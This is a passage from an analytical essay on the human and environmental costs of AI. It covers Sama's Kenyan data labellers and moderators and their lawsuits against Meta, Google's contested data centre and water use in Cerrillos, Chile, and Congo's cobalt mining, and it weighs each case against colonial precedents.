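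Sama and its employees disagreed about the conditions. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or about two minutes each at the upper end, while Sama said the number was 70. All four of the workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse. They called the counselling rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. Four anonymous interviews are too few to establish how common these experiences were, but Sama would hardly have paid a bonus worth 40 percent of the basic salary if it had thought the material was ordinary.

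In February 2022 Sama began a separate project for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50. Some were classed as child sexual abuse in a billing document. OpenAI said it had never wanted such material, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not viewed those images. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early. Employees said their managers also attributed the decision to an exposé of Sama's work for Facebook that TIME had just published. Most of the labellers moved to projects without the bonus, and others lost their jobs.

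### Content moderators and their court cases

The Facebook work was content moderation, which means deciding whether posts may stay on a platform, whereas labelling helps to train a model. People often confuse the two because both can involve horrifying material and Sama's Nairobi office did both. Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, and within two years the office was also reviewing content showing beheadings and child abuse, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Sama left moderation in March 2023, giving up a $3.9 million contract with Facebook and cutting some 200 jobs, and said it would concentrate on labelling images and video.

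Moderators brought the main lawsuits. The cases also matter to labellers because they will help decide whether a technology company is responsible for workers a contractor employs on its behalf.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions. Meta argued that Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court had no power over it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In February 2023 the court refused to remove Meta from the case. Amnesty International Kenya welcomed the ruling as a significant step in its *Statement on court ruling that Meta Platforms Inc/Facebook is justifiable* (2023). In March a larger group of moderators sued over their dismissal and alleged that Meta had told Majorel, a rival contractor, not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. In April a judge ruled that the court could hear this case too, and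 Meta lost its appeal in September 2024.

A separate case reached a similar result. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan legal organisation accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the High Court took jurisdiction because Facebook had a review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed the case. A company that has its work done in Nairobi can therefore be sued there, even for harm in another country, which gives companies that fear lawsuits a motive to send the work elsewhere.

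These rulings concern only who may hear the claims. In April 2026 the labour court moved closer to examining whether they are true. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* reported that the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to be cross-examined on a sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators. Several people who gave statements for Sama and for the workplace safety authorities must also appear. The case now combines Motaung's petition with that of 187 former moderators, who allege forced labour, human trafficking, discrimination, unlawful dismissal and damage to their mental health. The order matters because Meta's defence depends on how much control it had over the work, which written statements from its own staff could not settle.

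The evidence of psychological harm is much stronger for moderators than for labellers. Clinicians assessed 144 of Sama's moderators and found severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder in 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people*. Many of those assessed were suing, so the proportion among all moderators may well be lower, though even a much lower figure would be alarming for an office job.

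### Smart glasses and the end of Sama

In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had been labelling private recordings for Meta, although labelling images was supposed to be the safer business. Meta sells glasses with a built-in camera, and some owners agree to share their recordings to improve its AI. Fortune (2026) quotes a worker who had seen people undressing or using the toilet and doubted that they knew about the recording. Other clips showed sex or bank details. How disturbing the work is depends on what a client sends, and labellers have little say in that.

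Meta ended the contract less than two months after newspapers published what workers had revealed about a practice Meta designed. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama tried to keep the work, and on 16 April it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people, effective six days later. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, while Sama said nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement accused Meta of punishing workers for talking to journalists, and The Next Web reports that Meta did not respond to the accusation. The timing is consistent with Wambalo's account, but Meta may instead have wanted to distance itself from an embarrassing contractor.

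In April, Sama planned to keep labelling data and evaluating models, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. By 9 November it was liquidating (TIME, 2026). The lawsuits may have contributed, but Sama had another obvious reason to fail, having just lost the client behind much of its Nairobi workforce. The moderators were still waiting in November, when The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that campaigns for technology workers, issued a statement calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

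### The randomised trial of Sama's jobs

The best evidence in Sama's favour comes from an older study, *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) worked with the company to test whether its programme raised incomes. They followed 1,115 applicants to a free ten-day course in digital work, about 60 percent of whom were unemployed. The course was for low-income people aged 18 to 35 with a high school certificate and good English.

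The economists divided them at random. A control group of 281 got neither the course nor a job. Another 286 people could take the course but not apply to Sama afterwards. The remaining 548 could take the course and also got a referral for a job at Sama, although they still had to pass its interviews. This group was the largest because Sama had won a big contract partway through the study and needed staff. The comparison comes down to one equation:

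$$y_{it} = \beta_1\,\text{Training}_i + \beta_2\,\text{TrainingJob}_i + \gamma\,y_{i0} + \delta_e + \delta_s + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*y* is an outcome, such as earnings, for person *i* at survey *t*, and *y* with a zero is the same outcome for that person at the start. The two δ terms adjust for the months in which someone enrolled and was interviewed. Because people were assigned to groups at random, β₁ measures the effect of the course alone, and β₂ measures the effect of the course and the referral together.

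About two and a half years after the start, people with a referral earned 37 percent more than the control group, whose average was 13,440 shillings a month, a difference of about 5,000 shillings. They were 10 percentage points less likely to be unemployed and rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Women's earnings rose by 60 percent and men's by 26 percent. Only about half of the referred group ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who got the job was larger than these averages.

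The course had little effect on its own. After 16 months, people who had only taken the course were, if anything, doing worse than the control group, probably because some were holding out for office jobs they could not get. The men eventually recovered, but the women did not.

Much of the 37 percent difference in earnings came from working more. The referred group worked 22 percent more hours than the control group, so its hourly earnings were only about 12 percent higher. Extra hours benefit people who cannot find enough work, but the jobs provided steady work more than high pay.

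Random assignment makes these results far more reliable than Sama's own claims. Sama used to say that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years, a claim that Vota (2026) questions in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. The trial gives a reason to doubt it, because average earnings in the control group rose from about 3,700 shillings a month to 13,440 in two and a half years with no help from Sama. People tend to apply for training when they are out of work, and many of them find work later anyway. Comparing their incomes before and after wrongly counts all of those gains as the employer's effect.

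The last interviews took place about a month after Kenya imposed its first Covid restrictions in March 2020, before OpenAI's contracts began in November 2021 and before the glasses work, which came later. Atkin and colleagues say the jobs involved tasks such as tagging images and classifying data for clients like Google and Walmart. Higher life satisfaction among people in those jobs is not evidence about people who read accounts of child abuse all week. The trial also could not measure what happens to a worker when a client leaves and a thousand people look for similar jobs in the same city.

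### Profiting from a crisis

In a 2026 study of the same kind of work in Venezuela, Julián Posada draws on 38 interviews to argue that labelling platforms profit from the country's economic crisis. When a currency collapses, a few dollars a day can be worth more than a local salary, and educated people will take tasks at rates that workers elsewhere would refuse. A platform that offers its tasks worldwide can benefit from this without planning to, by setting a low rate and seeing who accepts.

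Thirty-eight interviews cannot show how common an experience is, or what the workers would have earned otherwise. Posada's subjects also worked through online platforms, whereas Sama's staff were employees with health care and a pension. But the argument points to a problem in interpreting the Kenyan trial. The trial compared Sama's offer with the workers' next best option, so the measured benefit grows when that option gets worse. In the spring of 2020, the control group's income fell sharply after the Covid restrictions and the referred group's did not, so the measured benefit rose without Sama paying anyone more. A gain of 37 percent is good news for the workers, but it could reflect either a generous employer or a terrible labour market.

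### The hut tax

Under British rule, the shortage of alternatives was partly deliberate. The colonial administration began taxing huts in what is now Kenya in 1901, and later added a poll tax for men who had no hut of their own. The taxes funded the government but also pushed people to work for European farmers, because families that grew their own food had few other ways to get cash. Officials and settlers said openly that this was part of the purpose.

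The administration also restricted Africans' other options. It reserved much of the best highland farmland for Europeans, and for decades it kept nearly all Africans from growing coffee, one of the most profitable crops. From about 1920 African men had to carry a pass, the *kipande*, which recorded their employment, and a man who left his employer without permission could go to prison.

Someone who signed on at a coffee farm in 1920 was, in a narrow sense, taking the best offer available. That did not make the arrangement fair, because the settlers who wanted the labour had helped shape the laws that made every other offer worse.

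No AI company did this to young people in Nairobi. Unemployment there is much older than Sama, and someone who turned down a labelling job did not risk prison. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it counts against calling the labellers' work colonial. The closest parallel is the moderators' claim that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. If that is true, the company that benefited from their labour took away some of their alternatives, though only for a few hundred people.

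### When a deal helps both sides and is still unfair

Defenders of labelling jobs usually argue that people choose them because they are better than the alternatives. The trial supports this for ordinary labelling, and workers have made the same point. Sama told its staff that it was ending the OpenAI project to protect them, and one worker recalled replying that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

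The defence shows that the workers gained, but not that the terms were fair. In an English case from 1903, the master of a ship in danger in a storm asked a tug for help. The tug's master demanded £1,000 before he would provide a rope, and the ship's master agreed. Both sides were better off than if the tug had sailed away, but the court cut the payment to £200 because the tug's master had used the emergency to get a price that nobody would otherwise have paid. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued more generally that a transaction can benefit both parties and have their consent, yet still be exploitative if one takes unfair advantage of the other's position.

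To apply this to pay, suppose an hour of labelling is worth *v* to the client, that everything except the labeller's take-home pay costs *c*, and that the labeller could earn *r* elsewhere. Any wage *w* between *r* and *v* − *c* leaves both sides better off. The labeller's share of the joint gain is:

$$s = \frac{w - r}{v - c - r}$$

For the OpenAI project, *w* was $1.32 for an agent at the bottom of the scale, and *v* was at least $12.50, since OpenAI was willing to pay that. The control group in the trial earned about 114 shillings per hour worked, which suggests that *r* was around a dollar. Sama's other costs, *c*, are unknown. If they were $9 an hour, the two sides had $2.50 to divide and the agent got 13 percent of it. If they were $11, the two sides had 50 cents to divide and the agent got 64 percent. So the ratio of $12.50 to $1.32 does not prove exploitation, though people who quote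 it tend to assume it does. But *v* was probably well above $12.50, because OpenAI could not have sold a chatbot that kept insulting its users, and a higher *v* makes the agent's share smaller.

The sum also leaves out the damage to workers' health. Someone who develops a lasting illness may lose more than the job paid. If so, the argument that both sides gain fails for that person, and showing that they were wronged doesn't require a theory of how to divide the gains fairly.

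Defenders have a good answer to the complaint about pay, at least. Most companies hire nobody in Nairobi, and nobody accuses them of exploitation. It seems odd that a company should do wrong by offering a job that improves someone's life when a company that offers nothing does no wrong, a puzzle Wertheimer took seriously. One reply is that people often have no duty to make a deal, but do have duties about how they behave if they make one. The tug could perhaps have stayed in port, but that did not entitle its master to charge whatever a desperate captain would pay. This seems right, but if fair terms are too expensive, the company may leave, and then the people the duty was meant to protect get nothing.

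### Would better terms drive the jobs away?

Sama's history gives this fear some support. Bad publicity came before it lost the OpenAI work in 2022 and the Meta contract in 2026, and workers lost income each time. Damages could also be much larger than wages. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former moderators in another case are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or roughly $28 million. That is about seven times the value of the moderation contract Sama gave up in 2023. Claimants rarely get all they ask for, but no contractor could take on such a risk for a contract of that size.

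If doubling take-home pay adds 11 to 16 percent to the client's bill, some clients would leave, but many probably would not. The closest evidence comes from *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* by Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse (2010), a study of Indonesian clothing and shoe factories that campaigners had targeted in the 1990s. Wages there rose a great deal without a significant loss of employment, although profits fell and smaller plants were more likely to close. The result may not carry over completely to labelling, which is easier to move than a shoe factory because the client only has to send its files somewhere else. But it does show that workers don't always have to choose between bad jobs and no jobs.

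Kenya's government has mostly sided with the employers. Gathimba describes it as hungry for outsourcing jobs and says it has effectively taken Meta's side. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that the matter reached the president after workers sued Sama. It also describes how Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are strengthening their presence in Kenyan state institutions without the public being told. Tech workers say that in December 2024 the president promised to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and they went to court to stop a bill they believed would do so. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they claim the parliamentary majority leader had confirmed that technology companies were threatening to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed.

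The government's wish for these jobs is reasonable, given the trial's results. But protection from lawsuits lets companies leave the cost of an injury with the injured worker, and it doesn't make workers more productive or jobs safer. To get the jobs and protect workers, the government could require clients to share liability with their contractors, which would at least put the cost on the party most able to pay.

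### The five tests

Labellers could quit, and they could refuse these jobs in a way that a mita conscript or a colonial taxpayer could not. Once hired, they had less freedom. OpenAI believed that labellers could opt out of any task without a penalty, but The Next Web reports that people who refused to view glasses footage risked losing their jobs. If the court upheld the moderators' allegations of forced labour, the conclusion that workers could refuse or quit would change for the moderators.

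Whether something is taken from workers without fair payment depends on the material they label. Tagging images for more than the worker could earn elsewhere is an ordinary exchange. An extra $70 a month is unfair payment for reading about child abuse if the work can cause the illness that doctors found in moderators and the employer leaves the worker to deal with it alone.

Most of the gain went to the client, and nobody in Nairobi got a stake in ChatGPT. Some of the $12.50 stayed in Kenya as rent, tax and managers' salaries, so the country's share was larger than the ninth that agents were paid.

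Data labelling has left less behind in Kenya than the Dutch left in Java, where food processing outlived the sugar trade. Sama depended so heavily on one client that it was liquidating within seven months of the layoffs. Its workers did gain useful experience. Those who had left Sama by the end of the trial still earned more than the control group, though this may be partly because the most capable found other jobs first. The moderators also formed a union in May 2023, Africa's first for content moderators according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It included people who had worked on material from OpenAI and ByteDance as well as Meta.

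Kenya differs most from its colonial past in the redress available to workers. Africans could not elect any members of the colony's legislature until 1957, whereas Kenyan judges have repeatedly refused to let Meta, one of the world's richest companies, leave the moderators' case. So the labelling work was not colonial in how it operated, and ordinary image tagging was hardly extractive either, since it raised incomes and gave people usable experience. The traumatic work was extractive, and the moderators' case will decide whether workers can get meaningful redress for it. If the court accepts that Meta was never responsible for the moderators, and Sama has nothing left after its liquidation, they will have no one to collect damages from despite having won the right to sue.

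## Chile: Google's data centre and the water of Cerrillos

Unlike the labellers in Nairobi, who had at least agreed to do the work, people who live beside a data centre usually have not agreed to it, yet they may share its water and power supply even if they never use AI. The best-known dispute of this kind is in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in the southwest of Santiago, Chile's capital, where Google has been trying to build a data centre since 2019. It became famous abroad partly through the water figure that Hao later corrected in *Empire of AI*.

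### Why data centres use water

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Fans and refrigeration can do this, but they need a lot of power. Evaporating water is often cheaper. Water absorbs heat from the equipment and flows to a cooling tower, where part of it evaporates and carries the heat away. Using less water usually means using more electricity. In a WIRED article republished by Undark, Molly Taft explains that many companies use drinking water because salty water corrodes the machinery.

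Withdrawal is all the water that an operator takes from a source, while consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. The main critique of Hao's figures is *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025), by Andy Masley, a blogger who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington. He points out that the study behind Hao's global estimate projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 but consume only 0.38 to 0.60 billion. Most of the withdrawal happens at power stations, which return nearly all of it. Hao had written that AI could "consume" the larger amount, and has since changed the word to "use".

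A permit sets the maximum a company may use, not the amount it expects to use. Companies ask for enough water to cool every server at full load on the hottest day of the year, and on most days they need much less.

### The wells and the lawsuit

Google submitted its plan through a subsidiary, Dataluna, and Chile's Environmental Assessment Service began reviewing it in July 2019. The environmental court's ruling, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental's *Sentencia R 271 2020* (2024), is the fullest account of what followed. Google wanted to run two server buildings for 28 years and cool them with groundwater from three wells on the site. To estimate the effect on the aquifer, it modelled 30 years of pumping at a maximum of 169 litres a second.

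Central Chile had been in drought since 2010. The national water directorate had restricted new pumping rights in the aquifer in 2005, and in November 2019 it stopped granting them because existing claims exceeded what the aquifer could sustain. Google had acquired four existing rights and got permission to move them to its own wells, so it did not need a new one.

A residents' group called MOSACAT found the figure of 169 litres in Google's 347-page filing and began a campaign. In August 2019, a month after the review started, residents asked the Service to open it to public participation. The Service refused because the request was late.

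On 31 January 2020 the water directorate also warned that a predicted 60-centimetre drop in the water level might be a significant harm, and that the company had not shown that the project could go ahead without a full environmental study. The Service asked for a clarification. A week later the directorate replied that the previous owners of the water rights had never paid the fee that Chile charges for leaving such rights unused. It reasoned that they had presumably been pumping the water already, so Google's wells would make no difference to the aquifer as a whole. The directorate admitted that it had no field measurements to confirm this, and called the company's information deficient. The regional authorities approved the project on 24 February.

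The municipality and 14 residents went to court. In February 2022 Google proposed replacing the cooling towers with air-cooled machines that would need no groundwater, so the municipality and 13 of the residents dropped their claims, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v Evaluation Commission*. Only Claudia Fuentes Lizama continued the case. Google's subsidiary argued that she had moved to another municipality and that the water no longer mattered. Only the government's and the company's lawyers spoke at the hearing.

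On 26 February 2024 the court nevertheless sided with Fuentes and partly annulled the approval. It held that the Service's opinion on air cooling was not binding, so the court still had to judge the project with the wells. No law required an environmental assessment to consider climate change, but the judges thought the authorities had to do so here because such a vulnerable aquifer had to be assessed in its worst possible condition. They also found the water directorate's change of mind contradictory and poorly reasoned. heise online's *Potential environmental impact* reported that in September 2024 Google abandoned the original design and said it would restart the approval process.

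### A shorter approval process

The process had become much shorter by the time Google returned in June 2026. A decree published that January, in the last weeks of President Gabriel Boric's government, raised the amount of fuel a site can store without an environmental assessment from 80 tonnes to 1,000. It also exempted power lines of up to two kilometres. Roa Núñez (2026), in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*, explains that data centres had required assessment because of their diesel storage and power lines.

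The new design stays within both limits. OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026) describes a $200 million project on 23 hectares, with 63 air-cooling units that use no water and a 400-metre power line. The site would hold 696 tonnes of diesel for 44 generators, almost nine times the old limit. Chile normally assesses any power station above 3 megawatts. The generators could produce 120 megawatts, but the Service did not count them because they are only for emergencies. On 16 October 2026, the Service decided that the project needs no environmental assessment.

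MOSACAT and its allies object that the project has the same owner, site and budget as the one the court annulled. In August they asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile. They argue that the government wrote the decree for data centres, because it raised the limits for storing fuel by factors of 12 to 83 but did not change the limits for producing or disposing of it. The difference is suggestive, but many other businesses also store fuel. Their complaint about procedure is stronger. Google supplies all the information for the decision, the public has no part in it, and they say only Google can appeal.

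In November MOSACAT took its concerns to the regional council and asked it to pay for an independent study. The concerns are now mostly about noise, heat and the risk of diesel leaking into the aquifer, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026). The residents got rid of the wells, but they also lost the assessment that would have examined what replaced them. The mayor of Puente Alto, elsewhere in greater Santiago, has asked whether a data centre planned there will be assessed, and said he did not want a repeat of Cerrillos (CNN Chile, *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos*, 2026).

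### How much is 169 litres a second?

If Google had pumped at the maximum rate all year, it would have used:

$$169 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 = 5{,}329{,}584{,}000 \text{ litres}$$

*Empire of AI* compared this with 5,097,946 litres a year for all the residents of Cerrillos, and concluded that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as they did. The residents' figure came from a Chilean government document that mislabelled cubic metres as litres, making it 1,000 times too small. A rough check would have caught the mistake, since 5.1 million litres a year shared among 88,000 people is 0.16 litres each a day, less than a glass of water. The correct figure is about 159 litres per person per day.

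After Masley questioned the number, Hao (2025) investigated, took full responsibility and published a correction:

$$\frac{5{,}329{,}584{,}000}{5{,}097{,}946{,}720} = 1.045$$

So the data centre could have used slightly more water than all the town's residents. Masley praised the correction but gets a much lower ratio, about 0.22, by estimating ordinary use. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, are allowed to take about as much water as the company wanted in Cerrillos, but they used only about 20 percent of it. Masley therefore assumes that the Chilean centre would have used about a million gallons a day, and compares this with the 54 billion litres a year that the local water utility supplies to about 650,000 people and to businesses. That is 3 percent of the utility's supply, or enough for 19,500 people, which is 0.22 of the town's population of 88,000. But Masley converts a million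 gallons a day to 1.77 billion litres a year, when it is about 1.4 billion, so the ratio should be about 0.19.

Hao keeps the maximum because nobody agrees on how much to subtract for a centre that does not exist yet, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked for 48 percent more for three data centres in Spain.

The table compares each possible amount with the same figure for the residents, 5.10 billion litres.

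| Basis | Billion litres a year | Ratio to residents' use |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of 169 litres a second (Hao) | 5.33 | 1.05 |
| A million gallons a day (Masley) | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| 20 percent of the maximum, as in The Dalles | 1.07 | 0.21 |
| Actual use at Google's Quilicura centre, 2024 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

The last row shows Google's own figure for its Quilicura data centre, which already operates on the other side of Santiago. The figure comes from GDA's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?*, a reprint of a September 2026 *El Mercurio* article. It is only a rough guide because the Quilicura centre may be smaller than the one Google planned for Cerrillos.

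Masley is probably right about ordinary use. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so evaporating 169 litres a second would remove about 400 megawatts. The emergency generators in the new design total 120 megawatts. If the old design was about as large, evaporating 50 litres a second would have cooled it at full load, with some extra water needed to flush out minerals. Hao's ratio is correct for what Google could have taken, but a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast of what Google would have taken.

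Hao calls the water potable and Masley calculates Google's use as a share of the utility's supply, but Google planned to pump untreated groundwater from its own wells. Neither compares Google's use with what the aquifer could spare, which mattered most in court. The water directorate's own reports implied that the aquifer could spare nothing. The distinction between withdrawal and consumption does not help Google much either, because its rights were "consumptive", which in Chile means that the holder does not have to return any of the water.

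Google's best defence came from the directorate, which said the previous owners had already been using this water. If that was true, the total pumped from the aquifer would not have risen. But the directorate acknowledged that moving the pumping to Cerrillos would still have lowered the water level in neighbours' wells. Also, nobody had measured how much the previous owners pumped.

### National averages and local wells

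Masley argues more broadly that data centres use very little water compared with farms, factories or golf courses, and that a country that hosts one is making "a simple trade" for more taxable industry. Chile's national figures support the claim about water. The country has 39 data centres, according to its industry association. If each used as much water as the one in Quilicura, together they would use about 18 billion litres a year, or around 0.05 percent of the roughly 35 trillion litres that Chile withdraws, mostly for farming.

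Even that is probably too high. The association says that no data centre built in Chile in the past five years uses water continuously, and Microsoft says it uses no water for cooling there. The residents' campaign may be part of the reason. Google offered to switch to air cooling two years before the court ruled, so the ruling did not force the change, but the campaign and the lawsuit had already begun by then. Antonia Berríos of FIMA, a Chilean environmental group, credits communities with changing the whole industry's practice. Companies also had technical reasons to move away from cooling towers, so it is hard to say how much the campaigns contributed.

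AI accounts for an even smaller share of Chile's water use. Google planned the Cerrillos centre years before ChatGPT, and Andrés Díaz, an engineer at Diego Portales University, told *El Mercurio* that Chile's data centres are too small to need the liquid cooling used for training AI. But growth in AI is one reason companies want more data centres. *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026) counts 36 in operation and 34 more planned, mostly in the outlying municipalities of greater Santiago.

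The usual reply to Masley is that people depend on local water supplies, and a national average can hide local shortages. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told Taft that water use by data centres is not a national crisis in the United States but will be a big problem in places that are already short of water. Cerrillos was such a place, and taking an amount of water that would be trivial for a full reservoir can matter a great deal when the source is an aquifer whose level is already falling.

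Other critics care less about the quantity of water than about who decides. Tironi and Albornoz (2025), in *Divergent Futures in a Damaged Territory*, interviewed people involved in the Cerrillos dispute and found that they disagreed about what progress is, as well as about water. These critics think it would be wrong to impose even a harmless project on a town that had no say. That goes too far if it means giving residents a veto, because hardly anyone would accept a power line or a landfill nearby. But residents can reasonably claim a hearing based on good evidence before the authorities decide. In 2019 the authorities turned down their request to take part, and in 2026 the procedure did not provide for their participation.

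### What Cerrillos would gain

If hosting a data centre is a trade, the town should get something in return, but data centres employ few people once they are built. In 2012 Google expected its first Chilean centre, a $150 million project in Quilicura, to employ up to 20 people. The new centre in Cerrillos would cost $200 million, but operators typically spend much of a data centre's budget on imported equipment.

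Chilean municipalities charge companies a yearly licence fee of between 0.25 and 0.5 percent of their capital, up to a limit worth about $590,000 in October 2026. If all $200 million counted as capital, Cerrillos would receive between $500,000 and $590,000 a year, or about six dollars per resident. If Google financed the subsidiary with loans, the town would get less. The national government taxes profits. At the 2025 rate of 27 percent for large companies, it would collect $2.7 million on every $10 million of profit. But the subsidiary's main customer is likely to be Google itself, so its profit depends on what Google pays it, within the limits of tax law.

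Chilean companies, hospitals and public offices may get faster and more reliable online services from a data centre in the country, but people in Cerrillos benefit from this no more than people in towns without one. Masley's trade may well be a good one for Chile but a poor one for Cerrillos. The government could correct this by sending more of the tax revenue to the towns that host data centres.

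### The nitrate industry

Chile once demanded much more from foreign investors. In the War of the Pacific (1879–1884), it took the Atacama's nitrate fields from Peru and Bolivia. Farmers in Europe and North America used nitrate as fertiliser, and manufacturers made explosives from it. British investors bought claims to many of the fields cheaply during the war, and by 1890 British companies controlled more than half of production. The richest of these investors, John Thomas North, also had interests in the railways and the company that sold water to the port of Iquique.

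Britain did not rule Chile, however, and the Chilean government charged an export duty of roughly a third of the nitrate's value on every shipment. By the 1890s this duty supplied about half the government's revenue and helped pay for railways, ports and schools. The workers did much less well. Many were paid in tokens that only the company store accepted, and in December 1907 the Chilean army killed a large number of strikers and their families at a school in Iquique. Later, chemists learned to make nitrate from air, and the industry collapsed, leaving ghost towns in the desert.

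So foreign companies can be very powerful in an independent country, and its government can use violence against its own citizens in ways that suit those companies. But independence gave Chile the power to tax, which is why it kept so much of the money.

Chile has the same power today but charges nothing per litre for groundwater. Under the Water Code of 1981, a law of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, the state gave away permanent water rights and let the owners sell them. Google therefore had to deal with the previous owners, not with the public. In Rüsberg's (2026) interview *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests*, Tania Rodríguez, a leader of MOSACAT, blames the state. "Completely" is too strong, since a Chilean court annulled Google's permit. But Rodríguez is right to look at Chilean institutions, because Chilean governments wrote both the Water Code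 and the decree of 2026.

Chile also has less bargaining power than it had with nitrate. The world's only large nitrate deposits were in the Atacama, whereas Google can put a data centre in Brazil or Uruguay, and governments as far away as India offer tax breaks to attract data centres. Chile's abundant solar power gives it some room to ask for more, though probably far less than a third of the value.

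### The five tests

Residents could not directly refuse the project, because the authorities made the decision. They stopped the part they most objected to, but it took a lawsuit that lasted more than three years and that all but one of them abandoned. If they had lost, nobody would have forced them to work or leave their homes.

Google never took the water. If it had, it would have paid the previous owners of the water rights but owed nothing to neighbours whose well levels fell, which would have amounted to taking without fair payment. The air-cooled design avoids this, though the neighbours may have to put up with noise and heat.

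The original plan was extractive, but the new one is closer to an ordinary industrial building that the neighbours do not want. Most of the gain would go to Google and its customers under either design. Chile got railways and schools from the export duty on nitrate, while Cerrillos would get a few jobs and a small yearly fee from a data centre. The opposition to the project has been more useful so far, if Berríos is right that it helped persuade other companies to stop using water.

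Cerrillos differs most from colonial rule in the redress available to residents. A single resident, with no lawyer speaking for her at the hearing, defeated one of the world's largest companies and a government agency. The government then changed the rules so that the next project would escape the assessment she had won. Chilean voters can press a later government to restore the old rules, which Javanese villagers could never do with the Dutch government, but getting a study of the noise from 44 generators through a national election would be slow.

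## Congo: minerals for AI hardware

The Democratic Republic of Congo mines almost three-quarters of the world's cobalt, dominating supply much as Chile once did with nitrate. It also exports copper and tantalum, which manufacturers use in servers. The link to colonial rule is unusually direct, because the railway to the Atlantic and some of the mines date from the Belgian period.

### Rubber in the Congo Free State

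King Leopold II of Belgium acquired the Congo Free State in 1885 as his personal colony, after promising other governments that merchants of every nation could trade there. He soon gave private companies control of large areas instead. Two of them collected wild rubber in the north and set quotas for each village. When deliveries fell short, their armed guards took hostages and flogged and killed people. *Blood Rubber* (Lowes and Montero, 2016) describes how the companies co-opted local chiefs, and how villagers struggled to meet the quotas as rubber became scarce. Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908, after an international campaign against these abuses.

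*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), the published version of the two economists' study, compares people living just inside the old concession boundaries with people just outside, much as Dell did for the mita. Leopold's officials drew the boundaries around river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so the lines are unlikely to follow earlier differences in wealth. People inside them now have significantly less schooling, less wealth and worse health.

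Lowes and Montero also surveyed people near one boundary to find out why. Village chiefs inside the former concession provide fewer public goods, and are more likely to have inherited their position and less likely to have been elected. This fits the history, since a chief who answered to a rubber company had little need to please the villagers. The villagers are more trusting than their neighbours outside it and more willing to share income, perhaps because they had to rely on one another.

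Leopold ruled the land on both sides of the concession boundary, so the comparison measures only the extra damage that the concessions did. The concessions were also more than 1,000 kilometres from today's cobalt mines. The study is good evidence that company rule through local chiefs can do harm that lasts a century, but it can't explain conditions in the mining towns.

### From Union Minière to Chinese ownership

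Those towns are in Katanga, in the southeast, where Belgian and British investors founded Union Minière du Haut-Katanga in 1906. Its early recruiters often used force, and many workers died of disease. From the 1920s the company built housing, clinics and schools so that workers would stay longer, but it kept the best jobs for Europeans. In 1941 soldiers shot dozens of striking African workers.

Congo became independent in June 1960. Katanga seceded eleven days later, with Belgian military help and Union Minière's tax payments, and held out until 1963. President Mobutu nationalised the company at the start of 1967, and its mines passed to a state company later named Gécamines. Belgian firms went on refining and selling much of the metal. Gécamines produced over 470,000 tonnes of copper a year in the mid-1980s. Output fell by more than 90 percent within a decade, after Mobutu's government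 had drained the company's revenue and a major mine had collapsed.

Congo then reopened the industry to foreign investors, and Gécamines kept minority stakes in many mines. The government often bargained badly or corruptly. The Africa Progress Panel, chaired by Kofi Annan, estimated in 2013 that Congo had lost at least $1.36 billion by underpricing assets in five deals. Today the largest cobalt export quotas belong to China's CMOC, Switzerland's Glencore and Eurasian Resources Group, which originated in Kazakhstan.

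Unlike the cases of Kenya and Chile, Congo has a documented chain of ownership, from Union Minière to Gécamines to the present mines, but Congolese governments made the decisions at several points along it. The railway is a stronger example of continuity. A British investor in Union Minière built the line from the Angolan port of Lobito to carry Katanga's copper to the sea, and the United States is now paying to restore the Angolan section for the same purpose.

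### What the minerals do in a data centre

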